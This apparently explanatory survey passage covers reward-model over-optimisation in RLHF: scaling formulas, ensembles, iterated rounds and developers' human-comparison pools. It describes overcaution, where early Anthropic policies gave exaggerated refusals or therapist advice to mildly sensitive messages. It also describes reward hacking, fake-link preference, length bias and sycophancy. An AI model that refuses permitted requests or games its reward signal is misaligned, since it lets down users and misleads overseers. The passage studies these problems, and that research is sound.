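Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy picks one. Best-of-n sampling involves no training, but it changes which answers come out. Its KL divergence from the original policy is

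KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for the best of 10 responses, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets how fast the gain rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 (a KL divergence of about 6 nats) and falls to zero when d reaches 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula based on results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

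Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the example, cutting β to 0.15 would raise the peak to 1.67 and move it to about 11 nats. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data.

Reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain, so a KL budget that suits one method may not suit the other. A KL penalty had an effect like stopping early and did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

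The reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). The study used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the formula.

### Why the gold reward falls behind

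A proxy's scores contain random errors, so the highest-scoring response tends to be one the proxy has overrated. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives how much of the apparent gain is real at a given proxy accuracy, assuming the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, with both the reward and the noise normally distributed. If the proxy orders 90% of random pairs correctly, about 90% of the gain in its score is real. At 75% accuracy half of the gain is real, and at two-thirds accuracy only a quarter is.

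Noise of this kind slows the gold reward's rise but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparison pool, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation produces answers far longer than any in the pool. The range of responses in the pool therefore affects how far a policy can move before the proxy's scores become unreliable.

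Accuracy alone does not predict when over-optimisation will occur. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels, then used each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. A proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with results from reinforcement learning. But proxies with similar accuracy sometimes behaved very differently. The gold reward hardly fell for any proxy under one gold model, and fell for nearly all of them under another.

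### A ceiling set by the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for the effect of data. They treat the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

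σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The gain therefore grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The proof has two parts, each of which gives a separate ceiling.

The KL budget limits how far the policy can shift towards better responses. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, raising the whole distribution by δ uses δ²/(2σ²) nats. A budget of K nats therefore allows a gain in mean reward of σ√(2K), and the proof shows that no policy within that budget can gain more.

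M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer's best estimate for any response that was never compared is the average reward. At best, then, the developer can identify the best of the 2pM relevant responses. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that response is on average at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. This limit holds however the developer trains the reward model, and whether or not the labels are noisy.

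Since the lower ceiling applies, a KL budget much larger than log(pM) gains nothing, and Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget of about that size. Dropping the small constants gives these figures:

| Relevant comparisons (pM) | Useful KL budget (nats) | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.7σ |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.3σ |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 4.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 5.3σ |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 relevant comparisons raises the useful budget by a third and the ceiling by about 15%. Doubling the ceiling reached with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

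The theory predicts where further optimisation stops helping, but not how much harm over-optimisation does. Its ideal proxy gives every response its expected gold reward given the labels, so optimising too far brings no gain but does no harm. Trained proxies have systematic errors, which cause the fall in gold reward in the 2022 curves. The budget is also a poor stopping rule for reinforcement learning, because some of the KL divergence comes from changes that don't raise the reward.

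### Testing the formula on 300,000 labels

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. They split each prompt's responses into 300 separate pairs and labelled the pairs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward reached. They optimised with best-of-n sampling and with a method that reweights the sampled responses as an ideal KL-penalised policy would.

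With noise-free labels, the curve a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n sampling, it explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Peak gain clearly grows very slowly with data, but the evidence for the square root is weaker because the curve in log M fitted almost as well. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels.

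The researchers also drew labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. The fit fell to about 95–96%, and for the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better than the square root of log M.

Each fit used ten data points, all measuring the height of the peak, so the fits don't test the recommended KL budget. The team added data by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The experiment therefore can't show whether a developer with a fixed labelling budget should label more pairs per prompt or use more prompts.

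### What the theory implies for comparison pools

The theorem assumes that the developer chooses pairs without knowing anything about their quality. Random pairs from one model meet this condition, but pairs matched by a scoring model or by the ability of the models that wrote them do not. The theorem also treats all responses as draws from one distribution, with no levels. It therefore neither supports nor rules out a stratified pool.

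It does show that the arrangement of comparisons can matter a great deal. To prove that a developer can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues compare each of about √(2M) responses with every other. For M = 300,000 comparisons, that means 774 responses with 773 comparisons each. Preference datasets usually use each response only once. The table covers several arrangements under the theory's assumptions, with noise-free labels, every response relevant and no limit on KL divergence.

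| Use of 300,000 comparisons | Responses compared | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 600,000 | 0.56σ |
| Groups of four, every pair within a group | 200,000 | 1.03σ |
| Groups of nine, every pair within a group | about 75,000 | 1.49σ |
| One group, every pair | 774 | 3.2σ |
| Knockout tournament | 300,001 | 4.6σ |

With separate pairs, the developer knows only that each winner beat one opponent. More pairs produce more winners but no way to choose among them, so the gain stays at 0.56σ. The knockout does best because it matches winners with winners, like the Swiss rounds in exam marking. Its pairings depend on earlier results, and Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive collection to future work. One wrong label can eliminate the best response, so a knockout would lose much of its advantage with real raters.

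These figures don't carry over directly to reward models, because the theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, whereas a reward model can learn from the text what good answers have in common. Although the experiment used only separate pairs, its gain on prompts the proxies had never seen kept growing with more data. The experiment therefore supports the formula as a description of how gain grows, but it doesn't test the proof's explanation. Comparing every response with every other may help a reward model much less than the table suggests.

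Simulations can also overstate the value of close pairs. A simulated labeller that always picks the response with the higher gold reward is equally reliable on close and lopsided pairs, whereas people are less reliable on close ones. Sun and colleagues added errors to their simulated labels, but they measured the gain only when choosing the best of 500 responses (5.2 nats), so their results don't show whether the quality gap between compared responses changes the point at which over-optimisation begins.

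### More responses or more prompts

Wen and colleagues examined whether a fixed labelling budget for reward models' test sets, rather than their training data, should go towards more responses per prompt or more prompts. A simulated rater following the Bradley–Terry formula ranked the responses by pairwise comparison, and the researchers measured how well accuracy on each test set predicted the optimised policy's results. For best-of-n sampling, more responses per prompt improved the prediction, but on a small budget the benefit faded quickly as the number of responses grew. For reinforcement learning, there was no clear benefit.

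The quality of the responses in the test set mattered more than which model wrote them. Testing on responses from the model being optimised did not predict the results consistently better than testing on responses from other models. For best-of-n sampling, the most useful tests paired a middling response with a poor one. For reinforcement learning, they paired a good response with a middling one, probably because the policy moves further and ends up writing mostly good responses. A developer could therefore choose test pairs of the quality that the policy will reach.

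Another way to use a training budget is to compare answers to different prompts. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) compared several methods for choosing which pairs to label, using models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Allowing pairs of answers to different prompts made learning more efficient in most cases, which agrees with Sun and colleagues.

### Several reward models and noisy labels

One defence against over-optimisation is to train several proxy reward models and trust a response less when their scores for it differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using open models and 46,000 prompts, and reversed a random 25% of the labels in some runs. Two raters who each mislabelled a random 25% of pairs would agree 62.5% of the time, near the low end of the 60–75% agreement that the paper cites for human raters.

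They trained five proxies on the same labels, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data, and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose the five proxies score one response 1.2, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 5.8, and all score another 1.5.

| Combined score | Disputed response | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.19 | 1.5 |

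One extreme score makes the mean pick the disputed response, while the two cautious rules pick the other. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, with or without label noise, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

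Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty (0.01) to prevent over-optimisation completely. With a single proxy, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

Ensembles work best against random errors, which differ from one proxy to the next. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, all five proxies will learn that preference and agree about it. Coste and colleagues reversed labels on close and lopsided pairs at the same rate, so their results don't show how well an ensemble would work on a matched pool, where errors are more common.

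### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

Another defence is to train a new proxy on on-policy responses in each of several rounds. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If k rounds cover a total distance d, and α and β stay the same, the extra gain is

β · d · log k

A second round adds 0.69βd, a third another 0.41βd and a fourth another 0.29βd, so each round helps less than the one before.

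Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of iterated RLHF with small open models. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Restarting each round from the original policy was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried on from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

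Training the proxy on the labels from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest round or a sample of fixed size. This may be partly because there was more data, as the combined set held four times as many comparisons as the alternatives by the fourth round. If the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons also applied to these models, a single round would have been too small to train a good proxy.

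The combined set is also a stratified pool with no comparisons linking the rounds, because both responses in each pair came from the same round's policy. Wolf and colleagues did not test pairing some new responses with old ones.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the proxy throughout training without new labels. The proxy also takes the policy's internal activations as input. After each training step, it learns from pairs of its highest- and lowest-scored responses. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 5.2 to 8.0 points, or 2.9 to 6.1 after correcting for length. But these pairs only repeat the proxy's existing rankings, so they cannot correct it where those rankings differ from people's preferences.

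### DPO on responses from unknown sources

DPO has no separate proxy to make more cautious. Some variants limit over-optimisation in other ways, but their guarantees require knowing how likely the source of the data was to write each response. That is impossible for a pool like UltraFeedback, which includes responses from proprietary models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement.

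The PEPO method splits the preference pairs into a few equal parts and trains a policy on each with a cautious version of DPO. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, after a correction, and rescales the results to sum to one. If three policies give one response probabilities of 30%, 28% and 2%, and another 20%, 22% and 18%, PEPO favours the second because all three policies give it at least 18%, while one gives the first only 2%.

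PEPO's guarantee depends on how often the pool contains the responses that a good policy would give. If a good policy always gives one particular answer, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that answer's share of the pool, so an answer that makes up 1% of the pool needs ten times as much data as one that makes up 10%. For ordinary DPO, the guarantee depends on the rarest response, even if it is a bad one. A pool for PEPO therefore needs plenty of good answers but need not cover everything else evenly. This reasoning is only a guide, because the proof covers a finite list of prompts and responses, and the data it requires grow with the square of the number of possible responses.

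When trained on UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. With two or three policies, PEPO's win rate levelled off instead. Splitting the data further made results worse for two of the models, since each policy then learned from fewer pairs. At its best point in training, PEPO's win rate was 76.1% when training a Llama model and 87.2% when training a Mistral model. The better of two rival cautious methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%.

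### What a simulated labeller leaves out

No simulation here modelled tiredness by making the error rate depend on how long a rater had been working. Under the formula of Aouad and colleagues, discarding a third of 10,000 relevant comparisons because the raters had been guessing would lower the ceiling by only about 2%, but guesses usually stay in the data.

The simulations also leave out biases that raters share, which is a more serious omission. They treat the gold model's preferences as the truth, so optimising for a bias in the labels would count as a real improvement. Suppose raters' scores are the sum of quality, with a variance of 1, and an independent taste for confident wording, with a variance of 0.25. Even with a perfect proxy for these scores, a fifth of the gain would come from confident wording. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup ignores this second source of over-optimisation,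 the difference between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

The gold model and the proxies are also the same kind of system, and may make similar mistakes. The gold model may therefore be easier for a proxy to imitate than people are, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is. Earlier teams also saw the rise and fall with human judges, so it is not just a product of simulation.

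Finally, a gold model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent raters who disagree. With real raters, the choice of pool can change which of two disputed responses gets the higher score, as the earlier example of a 60–40 split showed. A simulation could include such disagreement by labelling the same pairs with several gold models that score responses differently. The 600 responses per prompt that Aouad and colleagues generated would be enough to compare random pairs, matched pairs and matched pairs with links, and to trace the whole curve for each.

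## Developers' reports: collecting human comparisons in rounds

Developers who pay human raters usually collect comparisons in rounds. Raters compare responses from the current model, the developer uses the labels to train a reward model and a new policy, and the new policy generates responses for the next round. Reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, NVIDIA and a Chinese research team describe which responses raters compared and who the raters were. OpenAI and Anthropic also had people judge the trained policies, which the simulations could not do. But developers usually changed the pool, the model and the training method together, so their reports seldom show which change caused an improvement.

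### Why old pairs stop being enough

Suppose the scores of a model's responses follow a normal distribution, and raters compare 44,000 random pairs. Training then improves the model until its typical response is as good as the best of 16 old ones, which is about 1.77 standard deviations above the old average. Only about 4% of the old responses were that good, so about 65 of the pairs contained two such responses. The reward model now has to rank responses at a level where it was trained on almost no comparisons.

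Collecting pairs from the new model restores coverage, but these pairs are harder to judge. Best-of-16 responses vary only about half as much in quality as single responses. If one standard deviation in single-response quality equals one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, the average quality gap within a pair falls from 1.13 to about 0.6. Two attentive raters would then agree on an average pair about 54% of the time, down from 63%. Each new round therefore tends to move the pool towards close pairs, where guessing does the most harm.

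### OpenAI's summaries, 2020

The pool in OpenAI's summarisation project changed in this way, although nobody planned it. Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models, each on all the labels collected by then. Their label counts show what each generation added.

| Generation | New labels | Human-written summary against a policy's | Two summaries from one policy | Summaries from two policies |
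|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 31,124 | 50% | 36% | 13% |
| 3 | 5,231 | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| 4 | 17,564 | 26% | 57% | 17% |

About half of the labels in the last round (8,665) compared two summaries from the same reinforcement-learning policy. These pairs were the hardest in the project. The researchers agreed on only about 65% of them, compared with about 80% of pairs containing one summary from the supervised model and one written by a human.

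Human-written summaries appeared in every round, which linked the new policies to the old ones. They also helped the team check whether raters' standards were drifting. Most batches included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones, and each side's share of wins stayed roughly constant.

The project also provides direct evidence of over-optimisation from human comparisons. The team trained several policies, each with a different KL penalty, against a third-generation reward model, and labellers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation people liked them less even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. One policy mentioned in the paper had moved 250 nats from its starting point,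 compared with 14 and 18 for the two main policies.

Gaps in the pool may explain part of the decline. The reward model had been trained on about 47,000 labels, none of which involved a policy optimised against it. The fourth round added three policies that had been, which had moved 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. But the published curve comes from the earlier reward model, so it doesn't show whether the new labels postponed the decline.

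### Anthropic's three pools, 2022

Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, the public dataset that several later experiments reused, during its work on an early chatbot with 52 billion parameters (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Crowdworkers chatted with the model and chose between two possible responses at each turn, and the conversation continued from there. The two responses could come from the same model or from different ones.

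The pool grew in three stages. In the first, the responses came from a model trained to imitate a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In the second, a reward model trained on the first batch picked the best of several responses, usually 16, before raters saw them. In the third, which lasted about five weeks, the responses came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, and these policies were replaced roughly every week.

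| Source of responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Picked by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Successive trained policies | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The last column shows how often the final reward model predicted people's choices on test pairs from each pool. If it predicted them as well as possible, and every pair in a pool had the same quality gap, these accuracies would correspond to gaps of about 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7. We would expect this decline if better policies produce pairs closer in quality.

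Closeness may be only part of the explanation. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both responses scored highly, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest that such responses have similar scores, that good responses may take more ability to tell apart, and that the training data contain few of them. Collecting more of these pairs would help with the shortage but would not make them less close.

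Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, so pairs from the newest policy alone might cover too narrow a range. The team therefore had several versions of the policy, taken from different rounds and different points in training, answer raters at the same time. Comparisons between versions also showed whether the policies were improving and linked the levels of the pool.

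Anthropic identified about 20 crowdworkers who had produced some 80% of the data, and judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Unlike OpenAI, it did not filter workers by how often their labels agreed with anyone else's. Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, while OpenAI's researchers and labellers agreed 77% of the time on one set of summaries. Open-ended conversation may be harder to judge than a summary, but the low rate is also consistent with the suspicion of Shen and colleagues that HH-RLHF has noisier labels than most other datasets.

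### Two reward models as a check on each other

Bai and colleagues also tested for over-optimisation without collecting new labels. They randomly split the comparisons from the first two stages in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. They used the other model to score the policy during training.

The reward model used in training and the independent one gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model's scores were higher, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors particular to that model. Large reward models were more robust to this than small ones.

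Like an ensemble of proxies, this test can miss errors that the reward models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. For example, crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, so both reward models could learn to reward fake links.

Crowdworkers preferred versions of the policy from later in training, but not by the margins the reward model predicted. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of this mismatch to the policy's responses drifting away from those the reward model was trained on.

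A separate test used comparisons from outside the pool, covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward models chose the better response in 86% of them, but three of their mistakes were confident ones. In the worst case, they strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of how American presidential elections work over a response that admitted to not knowing. Anthropic's researchers had written both responses by hand, while the training pool contained only text written by models.

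Nearly all the responses in the pool came from models with 52 billion parameters. Training smaller policies against the same reward models was less stable, probably because the smaller policies' responses were unlike those in the pool.

### Testing a newer pool against an older one

The policies trained on all three stages of data clearly beat those trained on the first two. But the three-stage policies had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the newer responses might not have caused the improvement. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison, using only helpfulness data.

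They trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another on the same number of comparisons, about 15,000 from each of the three pools. Then they trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed pool.

Of the developers' reports, this one comes closest to changing the comparison pool with human raters and measuring the effect on the chatbot. It held the number of comparisons constant, so extra labels cannot explain the improvement. The result also supports the usual argument for collecting comparisons in rounds.

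The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of which responses are paired. Raters wrote their own side of each conversation, so the later pools differed in their prompts as well as their responses. Bai and colleagues also expect that their crowdworkers got better at the task during the project. The experiment compared an older pool with a mixture of old and new data, so it doesn't test whether each response should be paired with one of similar quality or with any response, regardless of quality.

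### When the raters' choices shape the pool

In a conversation, each choice also affects which responses raters see next. Anthropic's helpfulness raters picked the better response, so their conversations tended to improve. In the harmlessness task, raters tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The conversation continued from that response, so later turns contained few examples of a good reply to someone pursuing a harmful aim.

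As a result, some early policies during training gave the same exaggerated response to any mildly sensitive message, such as advising the user to see a therapist. When the team scored one policy on both kinds of prompt, its harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were well within the range. The team concluded that it had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness.

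A flat refusal is easy to learn and gets a high harmlessness score. A better reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to change the user's mind, but the pool contained little information on how to do that. The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also planned to have raters choose the best response in future, though some crowdworkers in early trials had found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful response.

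This episode shows that a comparison pool can be adequate for one goal but not for another. There were many harmlessness comparisons (about 44,000), but most came from the starting model and showed what to avoid.

### NVIDIA's specialist raters, 2025

More recent datasets draw on many more models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 pairs, each containing responses from two different models. The dataset uses 17 models, ranging from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters. The paper describes no attempt to match models by ability, so this is close to a global pool. Seventeen models form 136 possible pairings, so even sampling would give about 300 response pairs for each.

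More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, divided by subject. Raters of science and mathematics needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed software engineering experience, and raters of multilingual data had to be fluent in the language. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-point scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", with no option for a tie. They could also mark both responses as invalid, and the team removed those pairs.

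The published agreement is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (0 means chance agreement, 1 means perfect agreement, and large disagreements are penalised more than small ones). But the team calculated kappa after discarding many disagreements. For each pair, it kept only the three scores closest to each other, and it dropped the pair if even those three differed by more than two points.

Suppose five raters give scores of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response and positive numbers the second. The team would keep 1, 2 and 2, discard the two scores that clearly favoured the first response, and record a clear preference for the second. The pair would then count as one with high agreement, so the 0.89 doesn't show how often two raters agreed before the team discarded scores.

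When training reward models, the team also left out pairs whose three remaining scores had an average that rounded to zero. For example, scores of −1, 1 and 1 average 0.33, so the pair counts as a tie even though two of the three raters preferred the second response.

Anthropic also dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. OpenAI's summarisation team, by contrast, found in tests that including low-confidence labels was better than leaving them out, although they helped the reward model less than confident ones. Removing labellers who agreed less often with the others didn't help either. These results are for summaries, and nobody knows whether they would hold for pairs as varied as NVIDIA's.

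The share of pairs rated as close may depend on who runs the rating. In the general, science and code data, all from one supplier, most average scores were near 2 in favour of one response or the other. In the multilingual data, from another supplier, they were mostly near zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first supplier may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so produced responses of similar quality. Developers comparing the share of close pairs in two batches should therefore check that the same people judged both.

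### One dataset, two tastes

The reward models trained on the two groups' ratings also behaved differently. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained one on the English data and another on the multilingual data, then tested both on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can tell correct responses from subtly wrong ones. In the benchmark's hard questions, the wrong response has the advantage of being longer or more heavily formatted.

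| Training data | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (general, science and code) | 92.1% | 71.1% | 79.9% |
| Multilingual | 86.5% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Both together | 89.4% | 71.9% | 78.5% |

The reward model trained on the English data favoured longer responses much more strongly than the one trained on the multilingual data. When both responses were concise, the English model chose the right one 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. When the wrong response was longer, the rates fell to 59.8% and 78.3%. Training on both datasets together gave a lower overall score than training on either one alone. The datasets also differed in their prompts and response lengths, so the raters may not be responsible for the difference between the two models.

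The ranking reversed when the team used the reward models to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. Arena-Hard's judge is a language model, and the bigger gain may partly reflect a tendency of both the judge and the English reward model to favour longer answers. People did not compare the two trained models, so it's unclear which users would prefer.

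### Cheems: 40 comparisons a day

In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe their raters' daily work in unusual detail. They employed 29 professional annotators, all with a bachelor's degree, to build a benchmark and a training dataset for Chinese-language reward models. Each annotator compared about 40 sets of three responses in an eight-hour day, or one set every 12 minutes, and could look up facts while doing so.

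At that rate, the whole team could judge about 1,160 sets a day. The benchmark has 2,492 prompts with five sets each, so judging every set once would take about 11 working days, and having two people judge every set would take about 21. The time needed for careful human judgement therefore limits how many rounds a small team can run.

The five responses to each prompt came from a mixture of open and proprietary models, the smallest with 1.8 billion parameters. Each of the five annotation tasks covered three neighbouring responses. If the responses are arranged in a circle, these tasks cover all ten possible pairs, five of them twice, so no levels are left without comparisons linking them. But different annotators judge different tasks, so their preferences may conflict.

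The annotators first scored each response against written criteria, then directly compared only those with the same score, and finally checked that the full ranking was consistent. In effect, each annotator created a small stratified pool, with levels ordered by score. This avoids spending time on lopsided pairs, but it only works if the annotator applies the criteria consistently across levels.

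Wen and colleagues turned the judgements for each prompt into a graph, with arrows from better responses to worse ones. If the arrows formed a loop, an algorithm merged the responses in the loop and treated them as equally good. About 20% of human judgements conflicted with the final ranking on prompts from public datasets, and about 22% on prompts written by real users. GPT-4o's judgements conflicted more often, 26% and 32% of the time.

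Quality control was extensive:

- Two annotators judged each prompt without seeing each other's answers, and had to agree at least 90% of the time.
- They discussed any differences and settled them according to the guidelines, not personal taste. More senior teams decided the cases that remained.
- Two further teams each checked 30% of the work, and the project hid samples with established answers among the items they reviewed.

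These steps catch mistakes, but they also teach annotators to share one view, as discussion may have done among OpenAI's researchers.

The project also tested whether human labels were worth the expense. A reward model trained on 37,618 human comparisons chose the preferred response 85.2% of the time on the benchmark's public prompts, while one trained on 332,370 comparisons judged by GPT-4o did so 77.8% of the time. The benchmark came from the same annotation process as the human labels, which gave the first model an advantage. But that model also scored higher on RewardBench, an English-language benchmark made by other people, with 89.7% against 82.2%.

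Wen and colleagues got the best results by combining the two sources. They used the reward model trained on human labels to filter GPT-4o's judgements, then balanced the remaining pairs so that the longer response won about as often as the shorter one. Training on both the filtered pairs and the human pairs raised the scores to 85.7% on the public prompts and 91.9% on RewardBench. A developer could use this approach to extend a small, carefully judged pool, although the filtered pairs will also reflect any taste that the human annotators share.

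### Buying comparisons by the week

Commercial practice is harder to observe. In a 2026 update of his textbook, Lambert writes that no open model has been released with its complete human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. He names the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preferences. The balance of human and AI labels used to train the latest models is also unknown.

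Lambert describes how developers buy preference data. A small contract costs around $500,000 and may run for six weeks, with the supplier delivering a batch each week. The developer uses the first weeks to clarify the instructions, and often throws away more of the data from these weeks than from later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new labels should be visibly improving the model. As an example of a developer reporting such progress, he gives Meta's 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2.

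The schedule makes it hard to keep the pool matched to the policy. Suppliers plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so a developer cannot easily postpone a batch until a better model is ready. If training goes badly, then in the final weeks of the contract raters may be comparing responses from a model the developer no longer trusts. For this reason, Lambert uses "on-policy" loosely to mean responses from the current family of models, not necessarily the exact version in training.

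### Public votes and feedback without an opponent

Developers can also collect judgements from the public. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors compare responses from two models and can call a tie. Wen and colleagues trained the same 72-billion-parameter model on each of several public datasets and tested the resulting reward models on their Chinese benchmark. The one trained on Chatbot Arena votes chose correctly on 74.5% of public prompts and 71.8% of prompts from real users. The figures were 75.3% and 74.0% for HH-RLHF, and 76.8% and 74.8% for UltraFeedback, which was labelled by a language model. The datasets differ in size and subject as well as in their pools, so these small differences are weak evidence of the value of public votes.

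Chatbots also gather feedback on single responses, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some training methods use it directly. This feedback is easy to collect, but a generous user or an easy prompt can raise a response's rating, whereas in a comparison it would affect both responses equally. A reward model may therefore learn which users and prompts attract approval instead of which answers are good.

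Single ratings may also encourage sycophancy, since a user who sees only a flattering answer has no franker one to compare it with. Comparisons don't remove the risk, because people may still choose the flattering answer. Lambert raises a related question, credited to the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. Someone who has just stated an opinion may favour the answer that agrees with it. In Anthropic's 2022 project, the same crowdworker did both jobs. Having someone else judge would reduce this bias but make long conversations impractical, because each new message depends on which response the previous judge chose.
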